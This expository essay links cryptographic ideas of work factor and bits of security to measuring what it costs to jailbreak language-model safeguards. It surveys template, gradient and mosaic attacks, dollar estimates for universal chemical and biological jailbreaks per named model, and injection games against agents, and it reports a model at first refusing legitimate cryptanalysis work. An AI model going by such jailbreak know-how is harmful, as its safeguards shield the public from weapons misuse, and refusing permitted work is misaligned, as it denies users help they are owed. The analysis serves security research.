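where $\varepsilon$ is the attack's probability of success and $t$ is its running time, typically counted in uses of the cipher. Someone who tries $t$ of the possible AES-128 keys succeeds with probability $t/2^{128}$. With $2^{127}$ tries the chance is one half, with $2^{88}$ it is about one in a trillion, and with a single guess it is $2^{-128}$. The ratio is $2^{128}$ every time, so key search alone limits AES-128 to 128 bits of security.

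The chance of success does not always grow in proportion to time. In a search for collisions in a 256-bit hash function, the chance of success after $t$ hashes is roughly $t^2/2^{257}$ while that value is small. After $2^{64}$ hashes the chance is $2^{-129}$, so the ratio of time to success probability is $2^{193}$. After $2^{128}$ hashes the chance is about 40%, and the ratio has fallen to about $2^{129}$. Because the definition covers every attack, the lowest ratio determines the security level, and cryptographers say the function has about 128 bits of security against collisions, half its output length.

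Key length can be even more misleading. In September 2026 Eric Lu factored RSA-260, an 862-bit challenge number. *New RSA number factored* estimates that an RSA key of that length has about 74 bits of security, because factoring algorithms are far faster than trying every possible factor.

### The work factor

Computer security had a less formal version of this idea before cryptographers developed their definitions. In 1975 Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder published eight design principles for protecting computer systems. They added two more from physical security that they thought applied only imperfectly to computers. One was the *work factor*, the principle that designers should compare the work needed to get around a mechanism with the resources of a likely attacker. Their example was a four-letter password, which has $26^4=456{,}976$ possibilities. An attacker who types one guess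 every five seconds at a terminal needs about 26 days to try them all, while a computer that tests a million passwords a second needs less than half a second.

Saltzer and Schroeder warned that designers cannot calculate the work factor of many mechanisms. Sometimes no systematic attack exists, and an intruder can only wait for the hardware to fail or look for a mistake in the implementation. They thought it very difficult to estimate reliably how long either would take.

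Trained models present the same difficulty. An attacker has no list of keys to go through and instead searches for an input that makes the model fail, and nobody knows how to calculate how long the best possible search would take. Researchers can measure the effort required by the attacks they try, as they have done for the safeguards of language models, but this gives only an upper bound on the work factor, because someone may later find an easier attack.

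Papernot (2018), in *A Marauder's Map of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning*, observed that early work on evading classifiers considered the resources an attack requires, but that most of the recent work did not. Papernot attributed this to the surge of interest in image classifiers, whose inputs an attacker can alter almost instantly and at will. Papernot also noted that the work factor is much lower when the defender must commit to a design first, as cryptographic definitions assume.

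The work factor depends on the attack that requires the fewest resources, which may bypass the mechanism entirely. Papernot's example is the CAPTCHA, the puzzle websites use to block automated visitors. Making it harder for machines achieves little if an attacker can cheaply pay people to solve it. In *Attacking Machine Learning Systems*, Bruce Schneier expects most attackers to target the ordinary software around a model, as they usually do with encryption. Someone who wants a classifier to read stop signs as speed limit signs could break into the computer and swap the two labels.

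### Computation, queries and money

A bound on an attacker's effort must specify what counts as effort. In July 2026 Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the AI company Anthropic, found a faster attack on a version of AES-128 reduced from ten rounds of scrambling to seven. According to the cryptographer Matthew Green, in *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), the attack takes $2^{89}$ cipher operations and needs the encryptions of $2^{105}$ messages that the attacker chooses. The second number can exceed the first because the victim's machine does the encrypting. Bellare and colleagues include the time to answer queries in $t$, so under their convention the attack takes at least $2^{105}$ steps. At a billion encryptions a second, encrypting the messages would take the victim more than a quadrillion years.

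Running time can also leave out work the attacker did beforehand. The AES attack stores intermediate results in a large table and looks them up later. In a simpler case, where a system stores scrambled passwords, an attacker can scramble all 456,976 four-letter passwords once, save the results in a table, and then look up any scrambled four-letter password they steal. Bellare and colleagues add the size of the attacker's program to its running time, so their count includes the space for the table but not the work of filling it.

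The same table works on every user whose password the system scrambles in the same way, so the work per victim falls as the number of victims grows. Schneier thinks this is why attacks on encryption itself matter even though hacking is usually easier. An eavesdropper who can break a cipher can collect traffic in bulk and decrypt it later, while someone who breaks into computers has to spend time on each target and so must choose among them. Schneier thinks attacks on machine learning scale less well than code-breaking but potentially better than hacking computers one at a time.

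The defender can enforce a limit on queries, for example by changing the key after a set amount of data. But the limit does not restrict what an attacker does without queries, such as trying to compute a private key from the public key.

Computation and labour can both be measured in money, but prices change. Each time the price of computing halves, an attacker with a fixed budget can do twice as much computation, so the defender loses one bit of security. The price of expertise can fall as well. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) puts the cost of finding the AES attack at roughly $100,000 in usage fees, excluding the human effort of checking it. The model found the attack in a week, and two researchers, neither an expert in cryptography, then needed nearly a month to become confident that it was correct.

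An attack has to be discovered only once, since later attackers can run the published code. Anthropic helped build CryptanalysisBench, a set of 191 code-breaking tasks for AI models. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the five models tested each broke between 65% and 86% of the easier schemes and between six and twelve full-strength ones.

### How HAWK lost its security margin

The number of bits of security that designers claim for a scheme usually reflects the best known attack, so a better attack can lower it suddenly. This happened in 2026 to HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. Its designers had submitted it in June 2023 to a competition run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and in May 2026 it was one of nine candidates to reach the third round.

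The signature scheme HAWK relies on lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. Its public key describes the ordinary grid of whole-number points in disguise, and the private key removes the disguise. To support the scheme, its specification, *HAWK* (Bos, Bronchain and colleagues, 2025), gives a reduction showing that anyone who can forge signatures can solve a new lattice problem called omSVP. It also estimates how large the keys need to be, based on known attacks and experiments.

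The reduction gave less assurance than it might seem to. In 2024 other researchers found an easy way to win the game that defined omSVP, and the designers changed the definition to exclude it. They also acknowledged that omSVP can be solved efficiently at the sizes HAWK uses, and that avoiding this would require larger keys, which they chose not to adopt. They relied on the reduction to justify the design and on the experiments to justify the key sizes.

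The eventual attack used a symmetry of the lattice, a way of mapping the grid onto itself. In May 2025, van Gent and Pulles proved in *HAWK: Having Automorphisms Weakens Key* that an attacker who knew a suitable symmetry could halve HAWK's bits of security. They did not know how to find one, and concluded that their work did not affect the scheme. A year later, NIST was still cautious. A participant in the forum thread *Announcement of the 3rd Round Onramp Candidates* (2026) quoted NIST's view that a primary challenge for HAWK would be understanding its "relatively novel security assumptions".

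Mythos Preview found such a symmetry. Anthropic says that finding, developing and verifying the attack took about 60 hours and cost about $100,000 in usage fees. Several copies of the model worked together under one researcher, who mostly gave advice on managing the project. The researcher had a background in theoretical computer science but was not an expert on lattices. One copy rejected the key idea as infeasible before another made it work.

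Straznickas and Weis (2026), in *HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1*, set out the method:

1. The attacker uses the public key to construct a second lattice, in which a shortest vector (a step from one grid point to a nearest neighbour) encodes the symmetry.
2. An algorithm by Léo Ducas finds this vector. It works because the second lattice is close to an ordinary grid, and its hardest step is to find shortest vectors in about $n/2$ dimensions, where $n$ is the size in HAWK's name (512 for HAWK-512).
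3. The method of van Gent and Pulles uses the symmetry to recover an equivalent private key.

This is also a reduction, but it helps the attacker because it turns any solver for the smaller problem into a way to recover HAWK keys. The tools already existed, and two of them came from HAWK's team. NIST's *Round 3 Additional Signatures* lists both Ducas and Pulles among HAWK's submitters.

The attack roughly halves the dimension of the problem, but at the sizes HAWK uses, it removes less than half of the bits of security. Straznickas and Weis estimate that the number of logic gates needed to recover a key drops from $2^{150}$ to $2^{108}$ for HAWK-512, and from $2^{288}$ to $2^{182}$ for HAWK-1024. They also ran the attack on HAWK-256, a small version that the designers had provided as a target for code-breakers, and recovered a key in a few hours on a single server. Anthropic estimates the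 work for HAWK-256 at $2^{38}$, down from an earlier estimate of $2^{64}$. The discovery did not change the scheme itself, so the work factor of HAWK-512 had never been above $2^{108}$.

The designers withdrew HAWK on 29 July 2026, the day after Anthropic published the attack, although an attack that takes $2^{108}$ gates is still far out of reach and nobody had deployed HAWK. Academic cryptographers, as Schneier explains, call an algorithm broken once an attack beats brute force, even if the algorithm remains usable in practice. HAWK's main attraction had been its efficiency, and the designers explained on the Hawk website that simple repairs, such as doubling the parameters, would make it uncompetitive with other lattice schemes.

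The AES result made the best previous attack of its kind 200 to 800 times faster. It did not count as a break of AES, because it covers only seven rounds, three fewer than the full cipher, and attacks on seven rounds had existed for years. The model at first refused to work on the problem on the grounds that progress was impossible, and the researcher had to prompt it repeatedly. Mythos Preview made a much larger advance against LEA, a cipher for small devices. The best previous attack on 13 of LEA's 24 rounds needed $2^{98}$ pairs of messages and $2^{86}$ steps. The new one needs fewer than $2^{30}$ messages and runs in under an hour on a desktop computer.

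Attacks have weakened other schemes more than they have weakened HAWK. In 2022 researchers broke SIDH, another system meant to resist quantum computers, and a refined attack soon broke the low-security version in ten minutes and the high-security version in a couple of hours. Quanta Magazine's *Post-Quantum Cryptography Scheme Is Cracked on a Laptop* (2022) explains that cryptographers gain confidence in a system when enough people have tried to break it for long enough.

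Green expects ciphers such as AES to hold up better than public-key schemes, because their designers deliberately make them messy and hard to untangle. Cryptographers know only a handful of mathematical structures that suit public-key schemes, and Green thinks too few people have studied even the older schemes, including RSA, for anyone to be certain that no better attacks exist.

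## What it costs to break the safeguards of language models

Companies that offer language models to the public try to prevent misuse by training them to refuse requests for help with weapons or cyberattacks, and many add filters that screen the prompts and replies. These measures are called *safeguards*, and a *jailbreak* is a technique for getting past them. Testers usually report an *attack success rate*, the share of harmful requests on which an attack works within a fixed number of queries. This can hide large differences in effort. If an attack succeeds on every request at the first attempt against one model but only at the tenth against another, both models score 100% on a test that allows ten attempts. The success rate also counts all queries equally, although the computation behind them can differ by orders of magnitude. Since 2025 several groups have therefore measured the *attack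 cost*, in computation, dollars or hours of expert work.

### Risk as a function of computation

*Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) measures an attacker's effort in floating-point operations (FLOPs), the basic arithmetic steps of a computer. A language model with $P$ parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, needs about $2PL$ FLOPs to process $L$ tokens (words or pieces of words). This count doesn't depend on the hardware, and anyone who knows the price of computing can convert it into money.

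Suppose testers run an attack on $k$ harmful requests, one step at a time, and stop work on a request as soon as the model complies. Let $t_i$ be the step at which request $i$ first succeeds (infinite if it never does), and let $c(t)$ be the cost of step $t$. If the testers allow at most $q$ steps, the risk and the average cost per request are

$$R(q)=\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}\mathbf 1[\,t_i\le q\,],\qquad C(q)=\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}\;\sum_{t=1}^{\min(q,\,t_i)}c(t).$$

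The *risk-compute curve* plots $R(q)$ against $C(q)$ as $q$ grows. Ehghaghi and colleagues summarise it by the average cost at which the attack first succeeds on half of the requests:

$$C_{50\%}=\min_q\,\{\,C(q): R(q)\ge 0.5\,\}.$$

For example, an attack that costs 10 units per step might be run on four requests. It succeeds on one request at the first step, on another at the second, and on the others later or never. With two steps allowed, the risk is 50%. The first request cost 10 units and the other three cost 20 each, so the average cost, $C_{50\%}$, is 17.5.

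The study tested ten models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. It used three kinds of attack: a gradient-based attack, which needs white-box access; a refinement attack, in which a second language model revises the prompt; and an attack that uses ready-made templates. Each attack had up to ten steps per request, and another language model judged whether each reply was harmful. The table gives $C_{50\%}$ in TFLOPs (trillions of operations) for three sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models on a standard set of 200 harmful requests.

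| Attack | 0.5 billion parameters | 3 billion | 7 billion | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient-based | 20.0 | 173.7 | 399.7 | 20-fold |
| Refinement | 15.5 | 33.9 | 38.9 | 2.5-fold |
| Template-based | 8.2 | 13.4 | 22.8 | 2.8-fold |

The templates break the largest model with 22.8 TFLOPs, about one-eighteenth of the compute that the gradient-based attack needs. A tester who tried only the gradient-based attack would miss this and conclude that the largest model is 20 times harder to break than the smallest. The attack that needs the least compute sets the bound, and making the others harder makes no difference to an attacker who knows about it.

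The ratios also depend on which computation is counted. A larger model takes more compute to run, and the gradient-based attack runs the target more than a hundred times per step, so much of that attack's 20-fold increase would occur even if the larger model were no more resistant. The template attack needs only one reply per step. On the smallest model, most of its 8.2 TFLOPs go to the judge, which uses the same amount of compute whatever the target. If the attacker read the replies instead of using a judge, the template attack would take less compute on every model, but the amount would rise more steeply with model size.

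Model size does not work as a security parameter. Unlike a longer key, a larger model requires much more compute from honest users. Going from 0.5 billion to 7 billion parameters multiplies the compute for every honest query by about 14, and the template attack still succeeded on 94% of requests within ten attempts. The attacks are also fast. Testing all 200 requests with templates or refinement took between half an hour and an hour on a single graphics card, or less than 20 seconds per request.

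Ehghaghi and colleagues found that safety training had mixed effects when they followed one model, Tulu 3, through its stages of training. The template attack needed 9.2 TFLOPs against the untuned model and 52.4 after developers had trained it on examples of good answers. Two later stages, which trained it on people's preferences and then on tasks with checkable answers, lowered this to 40.9 and then 25.7, so the finished model took about half as much compute to break as the version trained only on example answers.

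Extra safety training against hostile prompts in ordinary language raised the compute needed for the template attack on another model, Qwen3-4B, only from 21.2 to 24.5 TFLOPs. The gradient-based attack, which searches for inputs unlike ordinary language, never reached a 50% success rate against the original model but reached it against the retrained version with 189 TFLOPs. The compute needed to attack the retrained version also differed about fivefold by subject, with harassment needing the most and cybercrime the least. An average over all subjects therefore overstates the compute needed by someone who only wants help with cybercrime.

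The published table shows an infinite cost where an attack never reached 50%, but this means only that ten steps were not enough. The results also set no limit on what untested attacks could achieve. The study left out *adaptive* attacks, which the attacker designs or adjusts to beat a particular defence, and Ehghaghi and colleagues expect these would lower the measured robustness.

### The price of a universal jailbreak

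The models in that study were small, and anyone can download them. FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for several leading developers, studied the flagship models of July 2026, which users can reach only through their owners' servers. Its *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) estimates how many dollars an attacker would spend to find a *universal jailbreak*, defined as one technique that works on at least 75% of the harmful requests in a domain. The five domains were chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyberattacks.

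Their attacker has a large pool of candidate techniques and tries them in random order. Each candidate first faces a cheap screen of eight requests. If it succeeds on at least half, the attacker tests it on 103 requests in total, enough to distinguish a technique that works 85% of the time from one that works 75% of the time with reasonable confidence. The search ends at the first candidate that passes. The expected cost is

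$$\bar c\;\cdot\;\big[\,8+\bar s\,(103-8)\,\big]\;\cdot\;\frac{|V|}{\sum_{v} w_v}\;\cdot\;r .$$

Here $\bar c$ is the average price of one attempt, which depends on the length of the exchange and the developer's charges. The bracket is the expected number of attempts per candidate, where $\bar s$ is the average chance of passing the screen. If 5% of candidates pass, the attacker needs about 13 attempts per candidate instead of 103. The fraction is the expected number of candidates the attacker goes through, where $|V|$ is the number tested and $w_v$ is the chance that candidate $v$ passes both tests. The last factor, $r$, corrects for near-duplicates. It is 1 when the successful candidates are all different and rises as they overlap, because ten variations on one trick expose a model less than ten unrelated tricks.

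Timm and colleagues built their candidates from 67 known techniques, which can be combined in more than 100 million ways, and tested 1,000 random combinations. They estimated these costs:

| Model | Chemical | Biological | Radiological and nuclear | Explosives | Cyber |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (SpaceXAI) | \$102 | >\$14.2k | \$136 | \$164 | \$206 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google DeepMind) | \$307 | >\$14.2k | \$393 | \$316 | \$581 |
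| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | >\$14.2k | >\$14.2k | >\$14.2k | >\$14.2k | >\$14.2k |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | >\$14.2k | >\$14.2k | >\$14.2k | >\$14.2k | >\$14.2k |

The dollar figures depend heavily on how well the attacker searches. Timm and colleagues estimate that finding a cyber jailbreak for Gemini 3.1 Pro costs \$581 with the screen and about \$6,200 if the attacker skips it and gives every candidate the full test. Shortening the screen from eight requests to three lowers the cost further for both models that broke. Skill matters even more. When an experienced tester chose 500 combinations by hand, 77% were universal in at least one domain against Grok 4.5, compared with 6% of the random ones. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the shares were 46% and 2%. The estimates also assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's software, so someone starting from nothing would have to spend more.

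### What ">\$14.2k" covers

In 12 of the 20 cases, Timm and colleagues found no universal jailbreak. The formula would then divide by zero, so they replaced the sum of the $w_v$ with $-\ln 0.05\approx 3$, from the rule of three. If 1,000 random candidates all fail, one can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3 in 1,000 of the whole pool would work. A random search would then have to test more than about 333 candidates on average to find one that works, and they estimated that search would cost \$14,200.

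They describe the result as 95% confidence that an attacker would have to spend at least this much, if a universal jailbreak exists. But the calculation supports this only for an attacker who draws candidates at random from the same pool as the testers and tests them in the same way. Even for that attacker, the bound applies only to the average cost, since a lucky one could succeed on the first draw. The bound also rises with the number of failed attempts. If the testers had tried 10,000 random candidates without success, it would have been about ten times higher for the same model. All 12 entries show the same figure, so we can't tell from them whether Claude Fable 5 is harder to break than GPT-5.6 Sol.

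The pool contains only *static* attacks, which the attacker prepares in advance and does not adapt to the target. Timm and colleagues left out adaptive methods, which they call dynamic, because searching against each live model would have been too expensive in so large a test. They acknowledge that these methods can be especially effective against the most robust models, where static attacks tend to stop making progress. The omission therefore matters most for the two models with the best results. The leaderboard does not show whether an adaptive attack on either would cost more than \$14,200 or much less.

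The biological entries are weaker evidence than the others. People checked a sample of the replies and found that the automated judge had missed a third of the successful biological jailbreaks. If its mistakes were spread evenly, a technique that worked on every biological request would score about 67% and fail the 75% test. They were probably not spread evenly, because some techniques passed the test for explosives, where the judge missed 27% and an even spread would have limited scores to about 73%.

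Timm and colleagues present their test as a minimum standard. A model that fails it lacks publicly described defences that other developers already use, but passing it guarantees little.

### Hours of expert work

Skilled attackers adapt as they work, so the time they need reflects some of what a static test misses. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, compares two leading systems released six months apart. An expert tried to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse requests in each. Jailbreaking the first system took ten minutes, because a publicly known weakness was enough. The second took more than seven hours and required a new technique. The institute calls this a 40-fold difference in effort. Both attacks succeeded at similar rates, so comparing success rates would have shown almost no improvement.

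A 40-fold increase is between five and six bits of security, which a cipher's designer can get by adding six bits to the key. The improvement here came from extra layers of protection, including better refusal training, models that monitor conversations as they happen, and quick fixes for any universal jailbreaks that testers found. The figure compares only two systems and depends on the attackers' skill. The institute expects that a novice would need far longer than seven hours.

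Progress has been uneven across subjects and models. Biological misuse is among the best-defended subjects, and the institute found the same model's safeguards much easier to break on other subjects. Simple, widely available jailbreaks still worked on some recent systems. More capable models were not reliably harder to break. In data from a public attack competition, a model's score on a test of scientific knowledge explained only about 10% of the variation in robustness. The institute attributes the differences mainly to how much work each company puts into its defences.

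The institute had found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested. FAR.AI, using static attacks, found none in two of the four flagship models it tested. The two organisations tested different models, so better safeguards in 2026 may explain part of the difference. But experts who can invent new techniques also test a model more severely than a fixed pool of old techniques does.

### Newer figures and a scale for severity

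More recent results mostly take the form of success rates. Gray Swan, a company that specialises in attacking AI models, publishes the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a record of safety tests that gives the chance that a single jailbreak attempt succeeds. In November 2026, the rate for Google's Gemini 4 Neon was 5.7% on requests about chemical weapons and 6.2% on biological ones. The rate for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra was 1.4% on chemical weapons. These rates aren't enough to work out how many attempts an attacker would need, because the same rate can arise in different ways. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, a chemical jailbreak would take about 18 attempts on average for Gemini 4 Neon and about 71 for GPT-6.2 Astra. But if a few attacks work nearly every time and the rest never do, an attacker who knew one of those few would usually need only one attempt.

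In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, proposed a scheme for rating individual jailbreaks. According to *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026), the scheme grades a jailbreak by the capability an attacker gains, its scope, and how easy it is to deploy. It is modeled on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which security teams use to rate flaws in ordinary software.

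Anthropic had published its own draft scale for cyber jailbreaks in July, which rates both what the attacker gains and how much effort the attack takes. The scale runs from 0 to 4, and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Two of its four components measure how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have and how many different tasks it works on. The other two measure how much work and skill it takes to turn a known technique into a real attack, and how easy the technique is to obtain. A published jailbreak gets the maximum score for availability, while one that takes months of specialist work to find scores zero.

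The scale measures whether a successful attack is worth anything, which cost alone does not show. Anthropic gives the example of a jailbroken model that finds Log4Shell, a notorious flaw in widely used software. In December 2021, before other tools could detect the flaw, this would have been a serious jailbreak. Today every scanner finds it, so the same output gives an attacker nothing new and scores zero. Because a jailbreak's severity can change while the model and the attack stay the same, severity is unsuitable as the winning condition of a security game. A jailbreak also can't be rated until somebody has found it.

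### Upper and lower bounds

The work factor $W(M)$ of a model's safeguards is the cost of the cheapest attack that exists. Testers can only measure attacks in some set $T$ that they have tried, and so

$$W(M)=\min_{A}\,\mathrm{cost}(A,M)\;\le\;\min_{A\in T}\,\mathrm{cost}(A,M).$$

Adding another attack to $T$ can lower the right-hand side but never raise it. If an expert breaks a model in seven hours, this proves that the model can be broken in that time, but not that every attack takes that long. The next expert may need ten minutes. FAR.AI's \$14,200 is a lower bound on the average cost of one search method over one pool of attacks, and the inequality can't turn it into a lower bound on $W(M)$. That would require an argument about all attacks, such as a reduction, and nobody has such an argument for the safeguards of a language model.

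Cryptographers often have to rely on the best known attack too, as HAWK showed. But experts have attacked AES in public for over two decades, and its safety margin is very large. An attack on AES-128 a thousand times better than key search would still need $2^{118}$ steps, which nobody can perform. The same improvement to a \$14,200 attack on a language model would reduce its cost to \$14.20.

Defenders can argue that they don't need a bound on every possible attack, because real attackers have limited money, skill and patience. Ehghaghi and colleagues take this view, arguing that a defender should aim for a cost "high enough to deter realistic threat actors" rather than perfect robustness. Blocking publicly known jailbreaks hinders people who cannot invent new ones, even if an expert could find another in an afternoon.

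This argument holds only if the attacker has no cheaper option, and often there is one. The launch post *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) is subtitled "Frontier AI Is Only as Safe as Its Weakest Model". An attacker stopped by Claude Fable 5's safeguards can try Grok 4.5, where a chemical jailbreak costs about \$100, if the weaker model is capable enough for the task. Once someone publishes a jailbreak, others can use it for almost nothing, so its cost no longer deters them. A company that runs its model on its own servers can then fix the weakness and force attackers to start again. Developers cannot do this for models with downloadable weights, and the UK AI Security Institute notes that attackers can cheaply remove such models' trained refusals and switch off their filters.

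The institute gives a more limited reason to make safeguards harder to break. It expects the cost of building a model with any given capability to keep falling, so dangerous capabilities will eventually be available in models without good safeguards. Strong safeguards on the most capable and widely used systems can delay that point. The institute calls the interval an "adaptation buffer", during which governments can strengthen their rules and society can prepare for the misuse that safeguards will not prevent.

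## Writing a security definition for a learned system

To prove a lower bound on the resources that every attack needs, researchers must first define what an attacker may do and when an attack succeeds. Suppose a company wants to write such a definition for a chemistry assistant, a language model that answers questions from students and laboratories but must not help anyone make a nerve agent.

### A game for a chemistry assistant

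The company might start with the rule that the adversary wins if any reply contains usable instructions. But an attacker can split a harmful task into questions that look innocent one by one. La Malfa, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Reflections and Fragments*, call this a *mosaic attack* and therefore apply their test for harm to the whole conversation. An attacker with several accounts can also spread the questions over several conversations, so it is simpler to judge what the attacker ends up with:

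1. The company fixes the assistant $M$, including its filters, and publishes the design.
2. The adversary $A$ sends $M$ up to $q$ messages, in as many conversations as it likes, and reads the replies. It may compute for up to $t$ steps.
3. $A$ submits a document. It wins if a panel of chemists decides that a trained chemist could make a nerve agent by following it.

The panel is slow and can make mistakes. Some researchers avoid relying on judgement by giving the adversary something exact to obtain. In one game from *AgentSecBench* (2026), the challenger draws a random string and the adversary hides a request for it in a document that an AI agent will read. Anyone can check whether the string appears in the agent's output. The game measures whether an attacker can control the agent, but not whether the result would hurt anyone.

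Step 2 gives the adversary black-box access. Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, complained that researchers use this term inconsistently and asked them to state exactly how much access they allow. *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (2026) specifies the access for a game in which the adversary must infer one secret bit. The adversary gets $k$ queries and sees only the sampled text, not word probabilities or the model's internals. If the chemistry company lets people download its model, step 2 has to give the adversary the weights, and the limit on messages no longer restricts the adversary.

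The baseline should account for what the adversary could do anyway, for example by copying from a textbook. The company can run the same adversary with a reference system $M_0$, such as a search tool for published textbooks, in place of the assistant:

$$\mathrm{Adv}(A)=\Pr[A\text{ wins with }M]-\Pr[A\text{ wins with }M_0].$$

An adversary that already has the instructions and asks the assistant to repeat them wins in both cases, so its advantage is zero. An adversary designed for the assistant may use the search tool poorly, so the formula can overstate the assistant's contribution, which is the safer error. Subtracting the best result that *any* adversary could achieve without the assistant would be a mistake, because every assistant would then count as secure. The instructions are a fixed text, so some short program prints them and always wins.

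The limit $t$ on computing time also fails, as it would for an unkeyed hash function, because a short program can have the right messages stored in it. An assistant therefore satisfies the definition only if every sequence of messages has at most a tiny probability of extracting its instructions. To make $t$ matter, the company can move training into the game by choosing the adversary first, then training the assistant, and then letting the adversary study it. A program written before training cannot contain prompts tailored to the trained model, so it has to use computing time to find them.

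The threshold has to be a fixed number $\varepsilon$, since the assistant has no security parameter that would let the company demand a negligible probability. It bounds the chance of success over a whole campaign of $q$ messages. If 10,000 people try, each within the limits, up to $10{,}000\,\varepsilon$ of them could succeed on average, so guaranteeing an average below one requires $\varepsilon$ below 1 in 10,000.

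### The framework of Villa and colleagues

An assistant that refuses every question would meet this definition. To rule this out, a cryptographic definition also requires the system to work for honest users, just as a MAC must accept honestly generated tags. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (Villa, Kohno and colleagues, 2026), the fullest recent attempt at a general definition, does the same. It describes any AI system, from a classifier to an agent, as two procedures. LEARN turns data into a model over one or more rounds. INFER takes a prompt, a context (such as the developer's instructions or a retrieved document) and the model, and returns a result. A predicate $\phi(\text{prompt},\text{context},\text{result})$ equals 1 if the result is correct, useful and harmless, and 0 otherwise.

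The first requirement, *completeness*, concerns the system without an attacker. The game trains the model, and a program $B$, which can read the data sources but not the model, chooses a prompt and a context. The system is $p$-complete if, for every efficient $B$, the result satisfies $\phi$ with probability at least $p$.

The security game adds an adversary, whose powers depend on four flags:

- *see_model* lets it read the model.
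- *inject_learn* lets it replace training data.
- *inject_infer* lets it choose the context.
- *black_box* lets it query the model before choosing its final prompt.

The chemistry company would set *black_box* if it runs the assistant on its own servers, and *see_model* if it publishes the weights. The adversary always chooses the final prompt and wins if the result violates $\phi$. A second predicate, $\psi$, uses the record of the game to cancel trivial wins, such as when an attacker who controls the training data teaches a model that elephants can fly and then asks whether they can.

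Villa and colleagues define the advantage as

$$\mathrm{Adv}=\Pr[\text{the adversary wins}]-(1-p),$$

and call a system $\varepsilon$-secure, for a given set of flags and a given $\psi$, if no efficient adversary has an advantage above $\varepsilon$. They also use the framework to argue that strict secrecy of training data conflicts with usefulness.

The adversary's computing time matters because the game includes training. The game applies $\phi$ only to the final result, so an adversary with the *black_box* flag can collect the pieces of a mosaic through earlier queries without those replies being counted.

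Villa and colleagues take $\phi$ as given but say that nobody can implement it, so running the game to the end requires people to judge the result. This also makes proofs harder. In the reduction for authentication codes, the algorithm built from the forger had to check whether the forgery was valid, but an algorithm built from a jailbreaker could not check whether the jailbreak had worked.

A more basic problem is that subtracting the baseline hides failures that occur without an attack. Suppose a system is 0.7-complete, so the baseline is 0.3, and an attacker gets a bad result 31% of the time. The advantage is only 0.01, although almost a third of the attempts succeed. The advantage can never exceed $p$, so a system that always fails has $p=0$ and counts as perfectly secure. Subtracting one half makes sense in the encryption game because a lucky guess reveals nothing about the message,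 but a dangerous answer can do harm even if the attacker needed no skill to get it.

$B$ need not behave like an honest user. It can submit a jailbreak that works on many models, or train its own copy of the system and attack that. Villa and colleagues note that the completeness game is the security game with only *inject_infer* enabled. A jailbreak prepared without querying the target therefore lowers $p$ instead of counting as an attack. Developers could avoid this by measuring completeness on honest users' requests and reporting the attacker's full probability of success next to it.

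### Combining a generator with a checker

The main theorem in the paper by Villa and colleagues concerns systems in which one model checks another. Suppose $\phi$ requires both $\phi_1$, such as harmlessness, and $\phi_2$, such as usefulness. A "creative" model produces a result meant to satisfy $\phi_2$, and a "boring" model decides whether that result satisfies $\phi_1$. If the boring model accepts the result, the user receives it. Otherwise, the system returns nothing. The theorem is that if both models are complete and secure for their own tasks, the combined system is complete and secure for $\phi$.

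The proof turns an attacker on the whole system into attackers on each part, which simulate the other part themselves. If every failure of the whole is a failure of at least one part, the probabilities add up:

$$\mathrm{Adv}+(1-p)\;\le\;\varepsilon_1+(1-p_1)+\varepsilon_2+(1-p_2).$$

If each of the four terms on the right is 1%, the bound is 4%. Each requirement depends on only one model, so the two layers' small failure rates do not multiply to give a tiny one.

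The proof sketch appears to miss a case. Suppose an honest user asks a question, the creative model gives a useful but harmful answer, and the checker correctly rejects it. Both models have worked as required, but the user receives nothing. If $\phi$ accepts an empty reply here, it seems to reward a system that never answers. If $\phi$ rejects it, the combined system can fail even when both models work correctly. The theorem needs another condition, such as that the creative model rarely gives harmful answers to honest questions.

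The argument is sound and much simpler when it covers only harmlessness. A harmful answer reaches the user only if the checker wrongly accepts it, however bad the creative model is. The chemistry company then needs a checker that withstands every efficient attacker. But the checker is also a learned model, and Villa and colleagues expect it to be about as complex as the model it checks, so the company faces the same problem in securing the checker.

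Such a checker may not exist. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove under a cryptographic assumption that for every language model there is another, with a similar running time, whose outputs are harmful by some standard but can't be distinguished from the first model's by any efficient checker. Villa and colleagues correctly reply that such a model violates completeness, so their own theorem does not apply to it, but this means that the theorem's premises exclude the difficult case. Ball and colleagues' models are contrived, and their result doesn't rule out a good checker for one narrow subject such as nerve agents. A company that could compute its winning condition would already have its checker, since, as Ball and colleagues remark, a filter would be trivial to build if harm were easy to recognise.

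### Whom the adversary stands for

The most obvious adversary is a person who wants dangerous help from the model. Money, time and the number of messages they can send limit this person, and the operator can enforce the message limit by closing accounts. The definition should set these limits to match the most capable attacker the operator wants to stop. A budget of a few thousand dollars may be realistic for one person acting alone, but it would be far too low for a government. If the model's weights are public, the only limits are the attacker's computing budget and skill.

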